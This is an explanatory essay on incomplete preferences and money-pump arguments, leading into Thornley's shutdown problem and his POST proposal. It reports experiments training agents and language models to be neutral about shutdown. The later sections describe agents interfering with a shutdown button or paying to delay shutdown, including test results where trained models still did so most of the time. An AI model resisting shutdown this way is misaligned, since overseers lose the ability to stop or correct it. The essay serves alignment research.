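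But the owner's choice now depends on their history, even though their preferences leave it open. They will refuse A− every time, just as if they preferred the album. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options divide into classes where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes, its choice will remain open between at least as many options as there are classes. The result doesn't cover the egg and the album, because the owner would prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. They can compare that option with both the egg and the album, so the options don't divide into such classes.

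Surprises can also leave the agent with no option that the policy allows. If a fire destroys the album, the owner may have to choose between A− and A−−, both of which are worse than the egg they turned down. The policy then needs a further rule, such as choosing the best remaining option. The owner may also discover too late that keeping the egg would have led to something better than either object. An expected-utility maximiser can suffer the same kind of loss, so we can't attribute it to the gap.

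Memory is a more serious problem. An owner who forgets that they turned down the egg will see only a gap between the album and A−, and may pay the dollar. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to remember rejected options to avoid this loss, because its utility function ranks whatever is still available.

A forgetful agent has to choose as if only the remaining options mattered, so it can't use the policy. If it knows that it will forget, it has a reason to take precautions, and Gustafsson's pump therefore has more force against it. The agent could still follow Bewley's inertia rule, which has drawbacks but requires it to know only what it has now. It could also settle every gap in its preferences with one fixed, complete ranking. This requires no memory of past offers, but the agent would then behave as though it had no gaps.

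So an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, but unlike an expected-utility maximiser, it needs a record of what it has turned down or a plan that it keeps to. This may be easy for a program with a reliable memory, but it is harder for one that starts afresh between offers or whose memory the dealer can erase.

### What the other money pumps assume

Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. He puts completeness first because his other arguments assume it. The argument for independence also assumes transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three other axioms.

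Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. This violates transitivity. But the money pump used on the coffee drinker works only if the agent would swap A for C at the last offer, and this agent might refuse. Gustafsson has no separate money pump for this case and rules it out by appealing to completeness.

The money pump for independence also misses some agents with incomplete preferences. An agent might prefer A to B but have a gap between a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the same lottery with B in place of A. The pump works on agents whose preference reverses when we mix in C. This agent's preference only disappears, and Gustafsson again relies on completeness to exclude it. For continuity, he uses completeness to exclude agents that have a gap between the middle option and some mixture of the other two.

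Some of his money pumps don't assume completeness. These target cycles of strict preference, cycles that combine strict preference with indifference, and preferences that reverse when we mix in a third option. An agent with preferential gaps therefore still has reason to avoid these patterns.

Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's argument for that assumption relies on completeness, so anyone who rejects completeness needs another reason to accept transitivity. Petersen's basic results need only Suzumura consistency, which Gustafsson can defend without completeness. But the multi-utility theorem of Dubra and colleagues assumes full transitivity and independence, so showing that an agent resists every money pump doesn't establish that a set of utility functions can represent its preferences.

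## Choosing between lotteries with incomplete preferences

The owner of the Fabergé egg knew what each swap would bring. An agent that doesn't know what its choice will bring has to rank lotteries, and if it has preferential gaps, it may be unable to rank the prizes. In two puzzles about such lotteries, an agent with gaps has to give up principles that seem obvious.

### Opaque sweetening

The first puzzle comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between the legal career A and the musical career B, and a small raise in either one leaves the gap open. A+ and B+ are the same careers with the raise. A fair coin decides which career the person gets:

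| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ |
| Y | B | A |

In this case, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, X looks better because both options give an even chance of law or music and only X comes with a raise. But if the coin lands heads, X gives A+ and Y gives B, and if it lands tails, X gives B+ and Y gives A. The person has no preference between the two outcomes in either case, so they know before the toss that they won't prefer what X gives them to what Y would have given them.

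An agent with a multi-utility representation compares lotteries by their expected scores on every function in its set. It chooses X over Y because X has a higher expected score on both functions. A+ scores (10.5, 2.5) and B+ scores (2.5, 10.5), so X averages (6.5, 6.5), while Y averages (6, 6).

Hare's argument for "taking the sugar" doesn't use the scores. It introduces a third option that gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. This option is better than Y however the coin lands, since B+ is better than B and A+ is better than A. It also gives the same chances of the same prizes as X, so a person who doesn't care about the coin itself should be indifferent between it and X. They should therefore prefer X to Y.

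The principle behind this is stochastic dominance, according to which an agent should prefer one lottery to another if the first offers better prizes with the same chances. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for using this principle even when some of the prizes aren't comparable.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* explains that the textbook definition first needs repair. The definition requires that, for each prize, the first lottery give at least as high a chance of something at least as good. A lottery with a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of (0, 0) passes this test against an even three-way lottery over (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), although (0, 0) is worse than every prize in the other lottery. The repaired test pairs equal slices of probability from the two lotteries. Every slice of the first lottery must be at least as good as its partner,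 and at least one must be better. X passes if we pair its A+ with Y's A and its B+ with Y's B.

### Judging the options one state at a time

Hare also gave arguments that the person may choose Y. In one of them, the person wouldn't prefer X's prize if they knew how the coin would land. They already know this, so it seems they can defer to their better-informed self and have no preference now. Miriam Schoenfield defends the same verdict. In a passage that Lederman quotes in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, she objects to "requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

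In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield propose a principle they call Competitiveness. Assuming that the choice doesn't affect how likely each state is, the principle permits an option if its result in every state is no worse than that of any alternative. To motivate it, they consider a person with a gap between A+ and B, who is choosing between A+ for certain and a lottery that gives A in one state and B in the other. Ordinary dominance reasoning doesn't apply because of the gap, but Bales and colleagues think the person must take A+, since it is better in one state and no worse in the other.

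A multi-utility agent disagrees even about this case if the states are equally likely. A+ scores (10.5, 2.5) and the lottery averages (6, 6), so A+ is better on the first utility function and worse on the second, which leaves the agent with a preferential gap between them. This isn't obviously a mistake, since only the lottery offers any chance of a career in music.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to both arguments for Y. To argue against deference, they describe two tickets, one that gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another that does the reverse. Before the toss, a person should be indifferent between the tickets, even though they can be certain that their better-informed self will prefer one of them however the coin lands. Knowing that our informed self will have some attitude is therefore not always a reason to adopt it,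 and defenders of Y have to explain why a lack of preference is special.

Francis and Gustafsson agree with Schoenfield that a preference between lotteries should come from what the person cares about in the prizes. Suppose law pays better and the artistic career is more fulfilling. X and Y give the same chance of the fulfilling career, so fulfilment favours neither. They also give the same chance of a lawyer's pay, but X adds a raise. Overall, the options differ only in money, which favours X.

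Lederman finds a more basic problem with judging options state by state. His example uses marbles and matchsticks, but the same problem arises with apples and oranges. Suppose an agent values each kind of fruit in proportion to its quantity and is neutral about risk. With the apple bet, it loses four apples on heads and gains four on tails, which is worth nothing on average. With the orange bet, it loses two oranges on heads and gains four on tails, which is worth one orange on average. The agent can value each bet without comparing apples with oranges, and an extra orange is better than nothing, so it should prefer the orange bet. But on heads the orange bet leaves it with four more apples and two fewer oranges than the apple bet, and on tails with four fewer apples and four more oranges. If it has gaps over both trade-offs, the state-by-state principle permits it to take the apple bet.

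The best-developed theory that permits Y, which Hare calls deferentialism and rejects, has stranger results. It lets an agent weight its values differently in each state. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a hundred apples on heads and takes one away on tails. If apples get a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, the toss is worth 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.999, or about −0.45. The theory therefore permits the agent to refuse an excellent bet that involves only apples, because the agent has a gap between apples and oranges.

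### Doody's theorem and money pumps

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, examines what he calls the Never Worse Principle, on which you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that if a plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences obeys this principle, it will violate transitivity.

Four gambles show how the conflict can arise. They use the same kind of swap as a proof by Francis and Gustafsson. Each column has a one-in-three chance of occurring, and the person prefers any of the careers to unemployment.

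| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Law, $1,000 raise | Music, $1,000 raise | Unemployment |
| Q | Unemployment | Music, $1,000 raise | Law, $500 raise |
| R | Music, $500 raise | Unemployment | Law, $500 raise |
| S | Music, $500 raise | Law, no raise | Unemployment |

P and Q are the same in the second state. In the other two, each offers an even chance of law or unemployment, but the legal career pays $500 more in P. So the person should prefer P to Q. For the same reason, they should prefer Q to R, since the musical career pays $500 more in Q, and R to S, since the legal career pays $500 more in R. None of these preferences depends on comparing law with music. By transitivity, the person should prefer P to S. But S is not worse than P in any state. In each of the first two states, one lottery gives law and the other gives music, neither of which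 the person prefers, and in the third both give the same outcome. Preferring P to S therefore violates the Never Worse Principle.

This makes some money pumps possible again. Suppose someone who obeys the Never Worse Principle holds P and swaps it for S, as their preferences allow. A dealer can then charge a small fee to exchange S for R, another to exchange R for Q, and a third to return P. Only the first swap is optional, and the person prefers to make the other three, whereas both swaps were optional when the egg's owner lost a dollar. That may be one reason to agree with Doody that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down would stop the series, but only by making the person refuse an exchange they prefer. His proof that the policy never requires such a refusal assumed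 transitivity.

A person who foresees the fees can keep P. A gap between P and S doesn't create a cycle of preferences, so the person's preferences can still satisfy Suzumura consistency, which is all that Petersen's basic results about plans require.

A stronger principle leads to worse trouble. Bales and colleagues explained their example by saying that an option is required if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson apply the corresponding rule for preferences to three gambles, again with equally likely states:

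| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | A+ | B | A |
| K | A | A+ | B |
| L | B | A | A+ |

J beats K in the first state, and there is a gap between them in the other two, so the rule requires the agent to prefer J to K. It also requires the agent to prefer K to L and L to J. These preferences form a cycle, which exposes the agent to a forcing money pump, even though all three gambles give the same chances of the same prizes. Bales and colleagues rely only on the weaker principle, which doesn't produce the cycle, but this means they can't use the stronger principle to support the weaker one.

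*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) says that preferences can in principle be coherent while being both incomplete and cyclic, and it finds both departures from the standard theory in its own experimental data. But no one has yet put such preferences into the form that the standard models of risk share. An agent that takes X doesn't need such a theory, because it can keep transitivity and give up only checking lotteries state by state.

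### Two trades and a coin toss

Taking X doesn't settle Lederman's puzzle. Suppose an agent could trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, and has a preferential gap between each trade and making no trade. Someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide which trade it makes. On average, the agent would gain one apple (½ × 4 − ½ × 2) and, likewise, one orange. It would gladly accept one of each as a gift, so it seems it should accept the toss. But however the coin lands, the agent will make a trade that it doesn't prefer to keeping what it has.

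Hare's argument doesn't help here. X was better than a rearranged version of Y, whereas no rearrangement of the coin's results makes either trade better than no trade. Someone who takes the sugar can therefore still accept a weaker principle, which Lederman calls negative dominance:

If an agent prefers lottery f to lottery g, then it prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

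When preferences are complete, this amounts to a rule that every plausible theory accepts: if every outcome of g is at least as preferred as every outcome of f, then g is at least as preferred as f. Lederman proves that an agent with gaps over both trades can't satisfy negative dominance together with the following assumptions:

- Its preferences are transitive, and it prefers more of either fruit if it gets no less of the other.
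- If the prizes in a lottery differ only in apples, or only in oranges, it is indifferent between the lottery and its average prize.
- It satisfies independence.

The proof starts from two simple games. A toss to win or lose four apples averages zero, so the agent is indifferent between playing and not playing, and the same goes for oranges. By independence, it is also indifferent between not playing and a roll of a four-sided die that combines the two games. We then improve two of the results:

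| Roll | Combined game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win 4 apples | Win 4 apples |
| 2 | Lose 4 apples | Lose 4 apples, win 4 oranges |
| 3 | Win 4 oranges | Win 4 oranges |
| 4 | Lose 4 oranges | Lose 4 oranges, win 4 apples |

The agent prefers the improved game to not playing. On a roll of 2 or 3, it gets four oranges and gives up two apples on average, so it is indifferent between an even chance of those two results and the trade of two apples for four oranges. Rolls 1 and 4 likewise average out to the other trade. By independence again, the agent is indifferent between the improved game and the coin toss between the trades. It must therefore prefer the toss to making no trade, which violates negative dominance.

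The assumptions about averages are stronger than the proof needs. Lederman obtains similar results for agents that dislike risk or care less about each additional apple. The results also hold if the agent accepts very favourable trades, such as a hundred apples for one orange. But the agent's preferences must have gaps in both directions. The results might not apply to an agent that was unsure only about giving up oranges for apples, not the reverse, though it is hard to see why anyone's preferences would be so one-sided.

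### What each side gives up

A multi-utility agent satisfies independence, so if it values apples and oranges as described, it violates negative dominance, as one did earlier when it preferred a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a certain (4, 4). Let w be the weight on apples and 1 − w the weight on oranges. The trade that gains apples is worth 6w − 2, which is positive if w is above 1/3, and the trade that gains oranges is worth 4 − 6w, which is positive if w is below 2/3. At least one trade is therefore an improvement on any given weighting, but neither is an improvement on all of them. A coin toss between the two trades is worth exactly 1 on every weighting.

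Lederman isn't fully satisfied with this. He agrees with other critics that Schoenfield's complaint fails in Hare's case, but thinks it has force here. The agent doesn't enjoy gambling and prefers neither prize to what it has, so it must care about some feature of the lottery as a whole. He finds this easier to accept if hard cases are vague, since the toss could then be definitely better even though neither trade is definitely better. Raz and Chang can't say this, because they think it is definitely false that either option in a hard case is better.

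Francis and Gustafsson make the same complaint against negative dominance. Suppose one job offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the first job, which offers more of both on average. They may have that preference even if they have a gap between the certain package and each of the other two. Negative dominance would forbid this preference, and so would make them care about how whole packages rank, beyond the money and holidays in them. This seems a good reply, and it doesn't depend on vagueness.

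Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, find a similar conflict in ethics. One lottery makes one of two people a lawyer and the other a musician, and a coin decides which is which. Another makes both of them better-paid lawyers on heads and both musicians on tails. If the careers are incomparable in value, no outcome of either lottery is better than any outcome of the other, so negative dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better. But it seems better for both people, because each has the same chance of becoming a musician or a lawyer as in the first lottery, and would be paid more as a lawyer. Tarsney and colleagues use this as an argument against incomparability, though they say that the most natural response for someone who believes in incomparability is to reject negative dominance.

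The other main option is to keep negative dominance and reject independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* develops a theory of this kind, in which the agent values a lottery at its average only if it can rank every pair of prizes in the lottery. A game that gives four of each fruit on heads and takes two of each on tails averages one apple and one orange, and the agent prefers it to not playing. The toss between the two trades has the same average, but the agent can't rank its prizes, so the rule doesn't apply. Lederman proves that this rule is consistent with stochastic dominance and negative dominance together.

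The drawback is that the agent must reject one of the two uses of independence in the proof. For example, it might be indifferent between the two halves of the improved game and the two trades, but not between the improved game and the toss. Allais's example doesn't help explain this. Philosophers who defend the usual choices in that example generally say that people *may* be averse to risk, whereas this theory implies that even a risk-neutral agent *must* violate independence.

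An agent can keep both principles if it gives up the assumption about averages. Lederman shows that a multi-utility agent satisfies negative dominance if its set of utility functions includes every one that never falls when the amount of either fruit rises. But this agent has a preferential gap between its present fruit and a coin toss that adds a hundred apples or takes one away, which is a serious drawback to accept for the sake of one principle.

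One could also treat the puzzle as a reason to require complete preferences, which can satisfy all of these principles at once. But Lederman thinks the puzzle should raise our confidence in completeness only slightly. If an agent knows that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good, it is hard to say what reason we could give it to form a preference between them. The difficulty of ranking gambles might also be weak evidence about how their prizes compare, just as disputes over what a casino bet is worth give us no reason to doubt which of two piles of dollar bills is worth more.

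A dealer could try to exploit an agent that gives up negative dominance. The agent would hand over half an apple for the toss, because it would still gain half an apple and one orange on average. The dealer could then offer to reverse whichever trade came up. If the agent has a gap between keeping the trade and reversing it, it might agree and end up half an apple short. But the agent doesn't have to accept the reversal, as in the single-souring pump, and Thornley's policy forbids it. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* similarly argues, from a puzzle about holidays, that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices.

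An agent that gives up independence instead can also avoid the money pump for that axiom. If it has only the preferences that Lederman's principles require, it prefers one lottery to another only when the first has an average prize with more of one fruit and no less of the other. Mixing in a third lottery therefore never produces the reversal that the pump depends on. Either way, the agent gives up an attractive principle about lotteries, but these money pumps don't force it to end up with less fruit than it could have kept.

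## Whether preferential gaps would survive training and reflection

An agent with preferential gaps may never lose anything to a dealer but still gain less than it could. Suppose the agent that could trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, is offered both trades instead of a coin toss between them. Its gaps allow it to refuse both and gain nothing. If it accepts both, it ends up with two more apples and two more oranges, which it prefers to what it had. An agent that valued apples and oranges equally would have accepted each trade. So an agent may have a reason to fill its gaps even if nobody can exploit them.

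### A committee whose members each hold a veto

John Wentworth once pictured an agent with gaps as a committee. Each member has complete preferences, and the committee accepts a trade only if every member favours it. This is the multi-utility model, with one committee member for each utility function. The agent above would have one member who wants apples and another who wants oranges, so it has a gap wherever the two disagree. Wentworth thought such a committee could keep its gaps without following a dominated strategy. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him otherwise and retold their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

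Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the new argument with an example about themselves. They share one pizza and get a few chances to swap it for another, and either of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agree in advance to drop these vetoes, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. The agreement gives the committee a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

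Whether both members gain depends on how often each swap comes up. In the fruit example, suppose the committee expects three offers of apples for every offer of oranges. Accepting all four would gain ten apples and lose two oranges, so the member who wants oranges wouldn't sign. But the members could agree to accept each offer of apples with probability one third. On average, they would then accept equal numbers of each trade and gain two of each fruit.

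Wentworth and Lorell generalize this trick. Suppose an agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them, as in every hard case we have looked at. The agent can adopt a preference for C over A with some probability and a preference for B over C with another. With the right probabilities, it ends up with C as often as before, but with B more often and A less often. They conclude that preferences with this pattern are unstable, because the agent can always do better by its own preferences if it commits to a more complete ranking. They present the argument as intuitive and leave a rigorous version to others.

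### Whether the agent has a reason to change

Thornley replied with a dilemma. If the agent foresees both fruit trades, it can compare a plan to accept both with a plan to refuse both, and it already prefers the first. It can follow that plan without forming a new preference between apples and oranges. If the agent doesn't foresee the trades, it doesn't know that its gaps will put it at a disadvantage, so nothing prompts it to change them.

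Wentworth objected that a realistic agent is somewhere in between, expecting more offers but not knowing which. Thornley answered that such an agent can still plan by treating the uncertain offers as a lottery. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being offered the orange trade after the apple trade. On average, a plan to accept every offer gains 4 − ½ × 2 = 3 apples and changes the number of oranges by −2 + ½ × 4 = 0. If the agent values each fruit in proportion to its quantity, it prefers this plan to refusing everything. If the chance is only 25%, the plan gains 3.5 apples and loses one orange on average. The agent then has a preferential gap between the plan and refusing, so it doesn't choose a worse option by refusing.

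This shows that an agent can get the gains from the committee's agreement and keep its gaps, but the gaps then have less effect on what it does. An agent that plans well will choose a plan that no other plan beats on both kinds of fruit. If it can also choose between plans at random, its plan will be best under some fixed weights for apples and oranges. This holds for the same reason that Levi's rule and the permissive rule agree when every lottery is on the menu. So over all the trades the plan covers, the agent behaves as though the committee's members had settled on an exchange rate.

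The agent's preferences still don't determine which exchange rate it acts on, and it may act on a different one the next time it plans. In Thornley's example, an agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then declines to trade A for a sweetened B. This is compatible with his policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent indifferent between A and B would have accepted the last trade. How far gaps survive reflection in practice therefore depends on how much of its future the agent plans for at once. If it made one plan at the start for everything that could happen, an observer would find no gap in its later behaviour. Few agents could make such a plan, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that committee members with different beliefs about future offers might not find an agreement they all like.

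They also acknowledge that it is odd for the members of their model to be short-sighted when they trade, vetoing anything that makes them worse off for the moment, but far-sighted when they sign the agreement. They suggest that this makes sense if the foresight comes from elsewhere, such as a designer or a training process that shapes the agent's preferences beforehand. Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer could have reason to fill a short-sighted agent's gaps, but adds that human designers can also decide to leave them.

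Ordinary training seems to remove preferential gaps. Developers often train agents in environments where each action earns a numerical reward and the agent can always tell what state it is in. Every such environment has an optimal policy that chooses the same action each time the agent is in a given state. An agent trained until it follows such a policy makes each choice the same way every time, and Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts such an agent as having complete preferences. If we want an agent with gaps, we may have to train it differently.

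### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

Thornley wants agents with gaps because of what he calls the shutdown problem. This is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved that several plausible conditions make this difficult. The agent in his theorem can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions:

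- The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care about a shift of probability from one to the other.
- It uses backward induction.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what results.

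Suppose the agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button to the one it expects if somebody does. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press it, and the agent can reduce this to 20%. The agent prefers an 80% chance of the better outcome to a 50% chance, and it doesn't mind interfering with the button, so it interferes. If it instead prefers the outcome it expects when the button is pressed, it tries to get the button pressed.

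These assumptions don't include completeness, and an agent with no preference about the button could satisfy all of them without touching it. Completeness comes in with a further result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. Thornley explains this using trajectories, which are roughly an agent's possible lives. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, it is indifferent, so any improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. It has neither reason only when the two trajectories are exactly tied, which is rare.

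An agent with a preferential gap between two options can lack a preference between them without valuing them exactly equally. Thornley therefore proposes that developers train agents to satisfy a condition he calls POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between trajectories in which it shuts down at different times. In his example, a badly misaligned agent prefers more paperclips to fewer when two trajectories are equally long, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many paperclips either contains.

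This gap is much larger than those in hard cases. A million dollars would settle the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but no improvement would settle a choice between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley sees no reason for gaps to have a maximum size. He also thinks POST should be easier to instil than good values, because it is simple and doesn't depend on what humans want. He intends it as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent good values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

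### From gaps to neutrality

POST is about trajectories of known length, whereas a real agent never knows exactly how long it will run. Almost anything it does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. The argument that POST would make such an agent neutral about shutdown has four steps:

1. The agent lacks a preference between a short trajectory X and a long trajectory Y. Thornley defines this behaviourally, to mean that it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.
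2. If an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it won't pay to change their probabilities. It prefers any lottery between X and Y to any lottery between a worse version of X and a worse version of Y, provided that both lotteries give some chance of each length.
3. So if an action makes things worse at every possible length and only changes how likely each length is, the agent doesn't take it. (This is neutrality.)
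4. Resisting shutdown uses up time or resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. So it doesn't resist.

In one example from the experiments below, an agent has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The agent could spend some of its time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but its summary would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. The script raises the expected score from 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would write it. A neutral agent wouldn't, because the script lowers the score for both shutdown times.

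The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, call a plausible prerequisite for competent agency. Not every orderly agent with gaps satisfies this condition, though it is natural to expect that someone who would toss a coin between two dishes won't bribe the waiter to bring one of them. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. One gives 10 to the long trajectory and 0 to the short one, and the other does the reverse. An even chance of each trajectory has an expected utility of 5 on both functions. If the agent gives up 1 unit of utility on both functions to raise the chance of the long trajectory to 90%, the expected utilities are 8 and 0. In the multi-utility model, the agent has a gap between making this trade and declining it, so it may sometimes make the trade. Neutrality therefore requires more than a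 gap, and experiments are needed to find out whether agents trained to satisfy POST also become neutral.

Thornley also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which covers actions that help at one length and hurt at another. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utilities at each possible length, and it chooses the option with the highest total. If writing the script changed the scores from 3 and 9 to 2 and 11, the total would rise from 12 to 13 and the agent would write it, whatever this did to the chance of shutdown. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

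The gaps mostly disappear outside training, because Neutrality+ ranks any two options that give some chance to the same lengths, and in deployment nearly all options do. Thornley therefore says these agents have complete preferences in deployment. They still aren't expected-utility maximisers, because they ignore the probabilities of the different lengths.

Their preferences can also violate independence. Suppose two options each leave an even chance of early and late shutdown. The first scores 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late, and the second scores 5 and 8. Neutrality+ favours the second option, whose total is 13 rather than 12. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or shuts down early with a score of 0. The average score given early shutdown falls to 1 for the first option and about 1.67 for the second. The late scores are unchanged, so the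 totals are 10 and about 9.67, and the agent's preference reverses. Gustafsson's money pump for independence exploits such reversals, so the agent may need to make plans and stick to them even if it has no preferential gaps in deployment. Thornley accepts this because he cares about whether we can train such an agent, not whether philosophers consider it irrational.

### Training agents to vary how long they run

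The training method gives an agent less reward for choosing the same trajectory length again and again. The agent goes through the same small environment many times in a row. On the i-th run its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is its score on the run, and m is the best score it could have achieved at that length. The fraction c/m rewards good work relative to the chosen length, so the agent gets nothing extra for the higher scores that a longer run makes possible. The other factor rewards variety. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that had always chosen the same length would earn only about a fifth of c/m by its 32nd run.

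The designers hide the agent's earlier choices from it, because an agent that remembered them would alternate between lengths. Without that memory, the best it can do is choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proves that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses every length equally often and does as well as possible at each. The paper also reports training simple agents in gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. Each map has a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned both behaviours, but each learned them on a single map.

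To test whether the behaviour carries over to new maps, Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 maps of up to five by five squares, then tested them on 200 maps built from designs the agents had never seen. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given how long it runs. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. PPO and A2C are two common training algorithms.

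| Training | Usefulness on new maps | Neutrality on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, variety reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, variety reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents always settled on one length, as we would expect if ordinary training fills gaps. More surprisingly, the agents with the variety reward were also more useful on new maps. The ordinary PPO agents did better on the training maps, scoring 0.947 compared with 0.886, so they seem to have fitted those maps too closely. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice protects against this, as other kinds of randomness in training do. Training on more varied maps also greatly improved neutrality on new maps. After a shorter period of training, PPO agents scored 0.524 for neutrality if they had seen only the 34 basic designs, and 0.805 if they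 had also seen reflected, rotated and shifted copies.

### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0.966 for neutrality. When they reviewed this work in October 2026, they found that their language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. They started again with four larger models, randomized the order of the options and let the models reason before answering. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* reports the new results.

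Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task and asks the model to choose when it will shut down and how good its work will be. For example, it might produce an analysis that scores 5 or 3 if it shuts down early, and 9 or 7 if it shuts down late. The variety reward trains it to choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and to avoid the 3 and the 7. The researchers then measured neutrality as they had in the gridworlds, using 500 prompts of the same kind about unfamiliar tasks.

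A further 500 prompts tested whether the models had become neutral in the sense that matters for shutdown. These prompts had the same form as the legal case example, so the model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely. The training had not involved probabilities. The effect was largest where the model had little to gain by paying, so the researchers added 300 prompts on which paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary reward, then for the variety reward.

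| Model | Neutrality | Pays to delay shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031, 0.798 | 87.0%, 67.7% | 70.9%, 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020, 0.759 | 98.4%, 93.4% | 90.7%, 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058, 0.648 | 86.1%, 66.2% | 75.7%, 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036, 0.880 | 94.4%, 75.4% | 92.9%, 71.2% |

The models learned to vary their choice of length very well. With only eight answers per prompt, even a perfectly random model would score about 0.90 on the measure of this variation. They almost always chose the better work at whichever length they picked. All four also became less willing to pay for a later shutdown, though nobody had trained them on that choice. This is evidence for the step from preferential gaps to neutrality, but a neutral agent would never pay, and on the main test these models still paid at least about two thirds of the time.

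The results also show that training can easily remove this kind of variety. Qwen3-14B scored 0.231 for neutrality before fine-tuning and 0.031 after training with the ordinary reward. The other three models' scores started lower and also fell. The experiments don't show whether a model that had learned to vary its choices would keep doing so if its developers later trained it with an ordinary reward.

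### Gaps, indifference and noise

An indifferent agent might also choose at random. As with the egg and the album, we can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by improving one option. The test prompts come close to doing this, because the scores vary widely between prompts. Suppose a model were indifferent between an early score of 3 and a late score of 6, and also between an early 3 and a late 9. By transitivity it would be indifferent between a late 6 and a late 9, but these models reliably choose the better work when the length is the same. So if their choices of length remain random across many combinations of scores, they have preferential gaps.

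However, the reported figures are averages over prompts about different tasks, and don't follow a single pair of options while one of them improves. The results could also come from a model that ranks each piece of work by how close it comes to the best available at that length, as the reward does. The best early work and the best late work would then always tie, so the model would be indifferent between them, but its ranking would depend on which other options were available. Such a model would also refuse to give anything up for a later shutdown, so if the only aim is to prevent it from resisting, it hardly matters whether it has preferential gaps or ranks work in this way.

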